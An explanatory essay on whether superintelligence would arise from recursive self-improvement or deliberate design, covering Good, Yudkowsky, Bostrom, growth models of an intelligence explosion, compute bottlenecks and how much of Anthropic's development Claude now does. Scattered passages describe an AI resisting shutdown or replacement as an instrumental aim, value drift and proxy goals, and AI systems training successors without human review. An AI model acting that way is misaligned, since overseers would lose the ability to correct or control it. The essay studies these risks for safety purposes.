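# Recursive Self-Improvement or Deliberate Design: Routes to Superintelligence and What They Imply About Its Goals

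## The two routes and why they bear on goals

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual fields. Nobody has built one yet. If one arrives, it might come mainly from AI systems that improve themselves or build their own replacements, or mainly from development that people direct. If people knew which route had produced it, what could they infer about its goals?

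The first route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or help design or train better successors, and each improvement helps to make the next. The second route is deliberate design, in which people choose what to build, what it should aim at and whether to accept each version. Modern developers rely on training, which automatically adjusts a network's numerical weights so that the network scores better on examples or tasks. Training can be part of deliberate design even though people do not write out the system's behaviour line by line.

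The two routes are a simplification. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence: running human-level systems at much larger scale, finding new kinds of algorithm, joining many agents into collectives, and recursive improvement. K. Eric Drexler has long argued for a version of the collective pathway. Several of the four could happen at once. To count as superintelligence in the report, a system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

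### What it means for a machine to have goals

We can talk about what a machine wants without assuming that it has feelings. I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing, considered the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). One of his replies was that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive.

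Suppose developers build an assistant for a phone company and want it to settle customers' problems. If the assistant pursues settled problems for their own sake, settling them is its final goal. Getting access to a customer's account history is then an instrumental goal, one the assistant pursues because it helps achieve another goal, in this case settling the problem. The developers may also publish a written specification (companies call it a model spec or a constitution) that states how the model should behave and why. But if training scores the assistant by customers' ratings, an assistant that learned to seek praise would also score well. Praise would then be a proxy goal, one that went along with success in training but differs from what the developers wanted.

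The assistant's goal system is everything in it that determines what it pursues, including its final goals, rules such as never revealing another customer's data, and its way of resolving conflicts between the two. Theorists often simplify this to a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. They then describe an agent as choosing the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P is the probability of outcome *o* after that action and U is the number assigned to *o*. If a full repair has a utility of 10, a failed one 0 and a safe workaround 5, then a repair with a 60% chance of success has an expected utility of 6, so the agent chooses it over the workaround. This description may not fit a trained network, since developers do not write a utility function into a language model.

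Goal preservation means that a system's final goals persist through changes to the system or carry over to its successors. Value drift is a gradual, unintended change in goals over successive modifications. For example, if each version of the phone assistant favors short calls slightly more than the last, the tenth could hang up on difficult customers.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument for the first route comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

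The first step of this loop is fairly likely to work. If the machine is the best that people could design, and it designs better than they do, then it can presumably design something better than itself. Each later step requires the new machine to design better than its own designer did, which the definition does not guarantee. In a 2007 analysis of self-improving AI, Hall noted that human intelligence might, given time, create an artificial intellect equal to a human, which could then create another of the same level, but that it does not follow that either could improve itself without limit. This leaves open whether the loop would speed up or fade, which growth models are used to study.

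Good's remarks about goals get less attention than his intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the outcome could range from Utopia to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1962 he had roughly described how people might do this. They would train the first machine much as they train a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, then teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger one. Good recognized that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for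 example by becoming larger. An early system's goals could therefore determine which kind of self-improvement happens, as well as the reverse.

Good saw deliberate design and machine design as successive stages of one process. People would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

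The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) takes credit for the term "seed AI", which names the starting point of this process, in a mailing-list post titled *Re: AI*. He defines a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new infrastructure through nanotechnology.

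Three years later, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fuller account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement by whether the improver itself gets better. Human culture improves itself only weakly, because accumulated knowledge makes more knowledge easier to acquire but the brains doing the work have stayed roughly constant. In a seed AI, an improvement feeds directly into the intelligence that makes the next one. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form by July 2026.

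In Yudkowsky's 2002 text, a seed AI is a designed object that people do most of the work on for a long time, unlike the popular picture of a small program that takes off alone. Yudkowsky set out four stages. In the first, the AI contributes no more than an optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what it does. In the second, it improves a handful of its own components, with little effect on overall progress. In the third, it does a significant share of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the advance. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make the same kind of improvement, but the programmers are better at it. Only after that would the AI's contribution match and then exceed theirs, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew where progress without programmers would begin. In the early stages the programmers also supply the measures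 by which the AI judges changes to itself, so on this account people make choices about its goals well before it takes over its own improvement.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

People now use Yudkowsky's and Good's vocabulary for processes that differ a great deal, and the differences matter for goals.

In the oldest sense of recursive self-improvement, a program rewrites its own code. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, searches for changes to its own code and adopts one only after proving that it is an improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, judged exhaustive searches of this kind infeasible in practice. Working systems test changes instead of proving that they help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, as *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*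 (2026) describes it, picks a coding agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and evaluates the result before adding it to the archive. Such agents usually edit the harness, which is the instructions, tools and memory around a model. When only the harness changes, the model's weights stay the same, and so do any goals that training put in them.

A program that rewrites itself also raises a puzzle about identity. After enough rewrites, little of the original code remains, and Yampolskiy asked what "self" could then refer to. He suggested thinking of the system as trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* makes sameness part of the definition. In its "hard" version, an AI creates a new version of itself with exactly the same memories and goals but greater efficiency. Defining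 the term this way doesn't guarantee that an AI's goals will survive the rewriting. An AI that lost its goals while rewriting itself would still have improved its abilities, and it would be odd for the definition to exclude that case.

A second process is a model training its successor. The old model may write training examples, choose rewards or run the tests, and the new model acquires its goals from that training. In SEAL, an existing small-scale system that is related to this process, a model generates material for updating its own weights. At full scale, AI agents would design and train the next generation without human review. The new model need not share its trainer's goals, even if the trainer aims for that, for the same reason that a model need not share its human developers' goals.

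The loosest sense of recursive self-improvement covers a research organisation whose AI tools speed up its work. The "self" that improves is then the whole organisation, including its staff, computers and models. Genewein and colleagues' definition includes this case because it counts any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and so produces systems that help still more. By "self" they mean only that the process feeds back into itself. Yampolskiy had called improvement by such mixed teams of people and AI "indirect" recursive improvement, but doubted that it counted as self-improvement while the human scientists stayed the same.

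Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun can depend on how a writer defines it. Scribner (2026), in the news explainer *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. The article also reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction. This falls short of the article's definition because humans still direct the work, but it easily meets the DeepMind definition. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also asks what the "self" is, in light of Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code.

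*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, separates bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where it also changes the standard. Nearly all of the papers study the bounded kind, typically with an automatic signal that scores each change and people who audit the results. This distinction is sharper than the three meanings above and more useful for the question of goals, because only an open-ended system could rewrite the test of what counts as better. A bounded system may still have quite alien goals.

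### Who improves the system, and how its goals get in

The survey sorts systems by what they improve and by who checks the improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both criteria take the objective as given. The everyday choice between "self-improvement" and "design" similarly treats two questions as one.

One question is whether people, AI systems or both together do the improving. The other is how the system gets its goals. Developers can write a goal in explicitly, as a rule or a measure the system must satisfy, training can instil one, or the system can inherit its goals from an earlier mind, human or artificial. Any answer to the first question can be combined with any answer to the second.

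| | Goals written in | Goals trained in | Goals inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People improve it** | A homing missile that engineers program to close on its target | A language model that engineers train on examples and rewards of their choosing | A computer emulation of one person's brain (hypothetical) |
| **AI systems improve it** | A Gödel machine that rewrites its code to score better on a utility function people gave it (theoretical) | SEAL, in which a model generates the material for its own weight updates | An AI that rebuilds itself and keeps its memories and goals (hypothetical) |
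| **Both improve it** | An early seed AI that tunes parts of itself by measures its programmers supply (hypothetical) | An experimental model that AI agents train under human direction | A brain emulation that people and AI tools later enhance (hypothetical) |

The columns in the table overlap more than they appear to. Engineers can train a new model on the outputs of an old one, a technique called distillation, and through this training the new model may inherit the old one's habits as well as its knowledge. A written specification also fits more than one column, because people write it but training has to turn it into behaviour.

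As each column shows, who makes the improvements does little by itself to determine the resulting system's goals. In the middle column, for example, human engineers can reward the wrong thing, and so can an AI system that sets its successor's rewards. Either mistake may produce a system with a proxy goal. The rows differ in who could notice the mistake and whether anyone still has the authority to reject the result. Because people can keep that authority even when AI systems do all the technical work, the two routes can overlap. If people still decide what to build, what it should aim at and which versions to accept, the process is both recursive self-improvement and deliberate design.

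### Why intelligence alone does not settle the goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a system's intelligence, high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goal could be. He called this the orthogonality thesis. For example, an extremely intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. If Bostrom is right, we can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence alone, so how it came about matters more than it would if all sufficiently intelligent systems ended up wanting the same things.

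The argument depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent can search for good plans in pursuit of any end, so the skill does not determine the end. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. The thesis would also hold if a very intelligent agent could have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommended, or if an agent could be very intelligent without having motivating beliefs.

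Bostrom's thesis is about planning ability, which is what would make a superintelligence powerful. This gives him a reply to the objection that a truly intelligent being would discover what is worth wanting. He can grant that moral facts may exist, and that anyone who fully understands them may feel moved to act on them, because a system could still plan superbly without the faculty needed for that understanding. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner. The reply does not refute someone who uses "intelligence" to include wisdom about ends, because the thesis does not cover intelligence in that sense.

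Defenders and critics of the orthogonality thesis both sometimes overlook its limits. Bostrom allows exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind may have no room for complex goals, and a mind that can modify itself and badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is or how easily developers could give a system whichever goal they liked. A given training method might produce some goals constantly and others almost never, so the route to superintelligence can be evidence about a system's goals even if the thesis is true. Knowing that a system is superintelligent rules out very few goals, so any expectation about which of the rest it has must be based on how it arose and what has happened to it since.

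### Three ways to predict a superintelligence's motivation

Bostrom named three grounds on which people might still make predictions, and each leans on a different kind of origin.

The most direct way to predict a system's goals is to rely on its designers' competence. If the designers can build a system that stably pursues a goal they chose, an observer can predict that goal before the system exists by finding out who will build it and what they want. This kind of prediction applies to deliberate design. It requires designers with the skill to give the system the intended goal, which under modern methods means training it without instilling a proxy instead. It also requires the goal to remain stable. Once AI systems start to modify themselves or train successors, getting the first version's goal right helps only to the extent that later versions preserve it. An observer who trusts the designers'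 skill but knows nothing about the later modifications can predict little beyond the first version's goals.

A superintelligence might instead inherit its motives from a human template. A detailed emulation of a person's brain might keep that person's motives, and might keep some of them even after being enhanced to superintelligence. Copying a brain is neither of the two main routes, though people would have to build the emulation and AI systems might enhance it. Bostrom advised caution even here, because the copying process or later changes could corrupt the original motives. Training on human writing is a weaker case than the one he described, because it gives a network a great deal of evidence about human motives without reproducing the brains that had them. One can stretch the idea to successors that inherit from an earlier AI system, but predicting their goals then requires knowing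 the earlier system's goals and having reason to think they survived.

The remaining basis for prediction is the instrumental reasons common to most goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so an observer may be able to predict those aims without knowing the final goal. This method doesn't depend on trusting the designers or on the system resembling a human mind. Bostrom expected it to become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. It is therefore the natural fallback for a superintelligence produced by a long chain of self-modification that nobody followed. But it predicts only means, so an observer might correctly expect such a system to avoid being switched off and still not know whether its final goal was to cure diseases or to count grains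 of sand.

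## Whether a self-improvement loop would speed up or fade

A long chain of self-modification would need a loop that keeps itself going, and Good assumed that the loop would. Each improvement makes the next round of research more productive, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

### A simple growth model

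Forecasters usually study the loop with hardware held fixed, so that only the software improves. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do when running it. Let R be the total research effort put into the software so far. The model sets S = R^r, so S doubles r times each time R doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, the AI labour available at any moment is proportional to S.

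To double S, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. But S is also twice as high, so twice as much labour is available. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. The total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but diminishing returns would not. If r = 1, every doubling takes a year and growth is steadily exponential. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the tenth takes 512 years. The software keeps improving in this case, but so slowly that the loop has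 effectively faded.

The model treats r as constant, though r should fall as software nears whatever limits it has. It leaves out human researchers, experiments that compete for computing power, and the time spent waiting for training runs to finish. It also treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this assumption some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

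S also measures only the ability to do AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "narrow" capability from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI might get very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can easily check each result, and improve much more slowly at work that is harder to check. Such a loop could speed up for years without producing a superintelligence, which has to excel in nearly all intellectual fields.

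### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the question as one about the return on reinvested intelligence. An AI uses its intelligence to get more computers, faster ones or better algorithms, and these let it do more thinking. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to k new ones. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose and then flattened out each time the team pulled a control rod a little further out. When k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

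The doubling was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but it illustrates that the speed of a loop depends on the delay between generations as well as on the return. An AI that improves by rewriting its software can build on its gains much sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

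He described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gains only log(*w*), and reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI with a high enough return on self-improvement pulls far ahead.

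Yudkowsky's main evidence that the loop would not fade is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each substantial gain in thinking did not require exponentially more natural selection. He also expected a seed AI's growth curve to be far steeper than that of human culture, because only the AI could reinvest its gains in its own mind.

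The evolutionary evidence counts against the most pessimistic view of returns, but we can learn little about r from it. Natural selection and engineering search in different ways, so a problem that was easy for one may be hard for the other. Yudkowsky called his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified". His point about reinvestment is stronger, although an AI's loop could still have a return below 1.

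### Hanson's replies

Hanson had argued against this picture in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He began with ordinary tools, which people often use to improve other tools. Sometimes a set of tools is so well suited to this that they all improve together in a burst. Hanson thought such bursts usually run out quickly and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve its tools in secret until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

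Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had a skilled team and was right about what the tools would look like years before almost anyone else. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

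Yudkowsky replied that the important factors were how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work and how much early wins help it win again. He thought these factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the point about speed, and he saw no reason why AI systems would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with good tools.

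Engelbart's tools left their builders' minds unchanged, so his failure is weak evidence about tools that do the research themselves. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss. A company could have thousands of AI agents look for small improvements, and they might replace his community of builders. But they could not as easily replace the users, whose experience comes from trying to get other things done.

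### Diminishing returns and estimates of r

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* collects several objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good ideas become harder to find, so a field needs more and more researchers to keep up its pace. A process with many essential steps can go no faster than its slowest step. Hardware and energy are limited, and performance at intellectual tasks has often risen much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad concluded that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

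The worry that ideas get harder to find is well founded. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that steady progress takes ever more research effort. AI research has also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data. But unlike a better crop, better AI software can supply the extra research effort that harder ideas require. The growth model already accounts for diminishing returns, which lower r, and they make the loop fade only if they push r below 1.

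The objection about performance depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A chess program's rating may rise by the same number of points each time its computing power doubles, but we can't infer from this how much more research a better AI would get done. Physical limits rule out endless growth but still allow a long run of improvement that ends far above human ability. Thorstad's point about slow steps needs a fuller answer, because it can hold even when r is high.

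Several researchers have tried to measure r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They include Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated r for computer chess. The last column of the table below applies the formula for doubling times to each estimate.

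| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
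| Eth and Davidson | Software doubling times and growth in inputs | None | 1–4 | 1 to 0.59 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. Small changes in the inputs can move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. Tadepalli gets an r of 1.07 from growth of about 2.5 times a year in AI efficiency and about 2.4 times a year in the staff of leading laboratories. The two rates come from different periods, and published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues count both computing power and staff as research effort, assume that everything grew about threefold a year, and get a return of exactly 1.

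All of these estimates also come from a time when people did nearly all the research. Ho and Whitfill think the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. How far software could improve before reaching its limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate on interviews in which people guessed at possible gains, and one of the two agreed in a comment on the work that the range could reasonably be much wider.

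### When part of the work stays slow

Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer, makes Thorstad's point about slow steps precise. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 90 hours of the work by a factor of 50. Those 90 hours shrink to 1.8 and the other ten do not change, so the project takes 11.8 hours, which is about 8.5 times faster. Even if the AI's share took no time, the project would still take ten hours, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold. Cutting the unchanged part from 10% to 1% would help far more, making the project about 34 times faster with no improvement in the AI's speed.

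Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers can sometimes do more of the work that has become quick to make up for work that is still slow, for example by testing a hundred rough ideas instead of thinking hard about one. Tadepalli builds a model in which this is possible up to a point. When AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, the maximum speed-up in the model is tenfold without substitution and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's preferred setting. The remaining human work still limits the speed-up, but the limit is much higher than Amdahl's law implies.

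Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks, so each gets less. A self-sustaining explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

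In the central case, capability progress has a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while efficiency has the return of 1.07 in the table. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. That share depends on the model and on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli says, it is not the probability of an explosion. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest, so the rate of efficiency progress is worth measuring better.

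A loop that has started to speed up may not keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of a system until another part limits further progress. Suppose the compute needed to train a model is the sum of what two processes use, and AI reduces only one of them. Once that process uses almost no compute, reducing it further saves almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

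Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop was already self-sustaining in September 2026. They estimate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Even accepting a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff, which they consider too high, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by only about 9% on average since early 2025, which would put the loop below the threshold. But the gain per point was probably rising over that period, so the latest models may have been closer to 15%.

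### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

AI research requires computers both to run the AI systems that do the thinking and to run experiments. If better thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, fixed hardware will limit even a superb researcher. Tadepalli's model leaves experiments out, so its 49% figure does not account for this problem.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examines the objection with a standard economic formula, in which the pace of progress is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ). K is computing power for experiments, L is thinking, and both start at 1. ρ describes how well one can replace the other, and when it is negative, the scarcer input limits the pace. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1 while an endless supply of superintelligent researchers makes L unlimited. The second term then vanishes, and the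 pace of software progress rises to only (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting value.

A ceiling of this kind would rule out unlimited acceleration but still allow a dramatic burst. If progress held at 30 times its present pace, ten years' worth would take four months.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that history does not fit the formula. Computing power for experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers at the frontier had grown perhaps a thousand- or ten-thousand-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become almost useless without more of the other, yet companies still wanted more of both. Davidson found this a convincing objection to the simple formula, but thought a better version would replace raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models.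 That number may hardly have changed, because the largest models have grown along with the computing power.

The same commenter asked how a company with OpenAI's computers would fare if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Its progress would presumably be slower, perhaps ten times slower. It would then be a strange coincidence for faster and better thinking to stop helping at exactly the level of today's researchers. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the revised formula. A defender of the formula could still reply that the slow company would have more computing power than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more.

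Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for good substitutes and below 1 for poor ones. Their basic estimate was 2.58. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier models, as Davidson's revised formula does, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

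An explosion is possible under the first result, good substitutes, if the returns to research are high enough. Under the second, poor substitutes, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if human researchers could have set one off without AI, which they find implausible. The data cannot settle which result is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' experiments. They assumed that every company always spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. If that ratio changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

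Better software might loosen the constraint by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If an algorithm needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. This helps if small experiments remain informative, but not if a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the largest model's size, because a more efficient algorithm improves the experiment and the model in the same proportion. Some algorithmic advances may also help only at larger scale, so a loop on fixed hardware would produce good ideas that it could not fully use.

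Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test that would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power to see which shortage slows them more. They also suggest a cheaper version that replaces some of the people with AI agents. Until someone runs such a test, any judgement about whether computing power is a bottleneck depends largely on how large an experiment must be to teach researchers anything.

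### Superintelligence without a self-sustaining loop

Superintelligence remains possible even if a self-improvement loop fades. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argues that ordinary improvements could add up to a mild form of it. He divides an AI into levels (its hardware, what it learns, its code and its goal system) and these into about 30 sublevels. Returns diminish at each of them, but gains at different levels can multiply. If an AI or its developers improved each of 30 sublevels by 20%, and all the gains multiplied, the total would be about 240-fold, even if no improvement made the next one easier.

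Gains do not always multiply, however. If two burdens add together, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, removing one leaves the other unchanged. Turchin's argument makes it plausible that moderate gains at many levels could take an AI past human ability, but it does not show how far.

Turchin also argues that a self-improving AI may slow down because it has to test each change. A programmer needs more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions of a chess program to confirm a 1% improvement, which takes about a day on a home computer. A general AI has far more ways to fail, and the number of possible internal states grows exponentially as it becomes more complex. Once it is better than people at a task, it also runs out of test problems of known difficulty. Parallel computers would shorten the testing, but they would use hardware that the AI also needs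 for research. An AI that skipped the tests would improve itself faster but accumulate errors.

### The main route or a minor aid

Self-improvement would be the main route if AI systems could do nearly all the research, including choosing what to work on, and if r stayed above 1 for many doublings on existing hardware. Small experiments would also have to remain useful, and gains in AI research would have to carry over to other fields. New versions might then arrive faster than people could examine them. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would take 16 days with r = 2 and eight months with r = 1.07. The slower pace would leave far more time to find out whether a version's goals had changed.

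If r is below 1, or if essential work stays slow, self-improvement would be a minor aid to design. AI might still make researchers several times more productive, but sustained progress would require people to keep paying for chips, data and staff. At each large purchase, they could decide what to build next and whether the last version was acceptable. Superintelligence could still arrive this way, through the accumulation that Turchin describes or through larger computers. A loop with a ceiling would be an intermediate case, in which a burst of rapid self-improvement ends when experiments run short.

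People could also influence whether the loop speeds up or fades. According to Tadepalli, reducing the return on efficiency by about 6% from its central estimate would prevent an explosion in the model, however fast capability improved. If the true return is much higher, as it may be, the reduction would have to be larger.

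## How much of AI development AI systems do today

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but people there still directed most of the work. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The table sorts its evidence by stage of model development.

| Stage | What people at Anthropic do | What Claude does |
|---|---|---|
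| Choosing problems | Decide which problems matter | Performs much worse than people |
| Designing experiments | Usually set the goal and the measure of success | Works out the method, and in one safety project designed every experiment |
| Writing code | Direct and review the work | Writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges |
| Running experiments | Correct Claude or take over when a session goes wrong | Runs the code, finds faults and tries again |
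| Judging results | Decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach | Compares results with a fixed measure and suggests next steps |
| Approving changes | Review code, more slowly than Claude can write it | Checks each proposed change for bugs before it can merge |

Anthropic compares these tasks to the stages of an engineer's career. A beginner gets a specific fault to fix, an experienced engineer gets a broader goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build. Claude can now do much of the work at the first two stages. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

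On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. The figure relies on a Claude model's judgement of which sessions succeeded. The rate may also have risen because staff got better at picking tasks that suit Claude.

### What eight times as much code means

The 80% figure is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production code in May 2026 that the company can attribute to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines are in files that other software generates. Before Anthropic previewed its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. But the share is weak evidence of who had the ideas, because Claude's lines count the same whether an engineer specified every function or gave Claude a vague goal.

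The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code, and rose faster once models could work alone for long periods. Anthropic acknowledges that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

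Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has tried to work out what the eightfold rise in engineers' code output implies about research progress. A simple calculation from the discussion of his analysis assumes that engineers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as planning. Amdahl's law then implies that even instant coding could only double their output. Since their output rose eightfold, either AI has also sped up the other work or engineers now do much less of it per line of code. If they do less of it, eight times the code could mean far less than eight times the progress.

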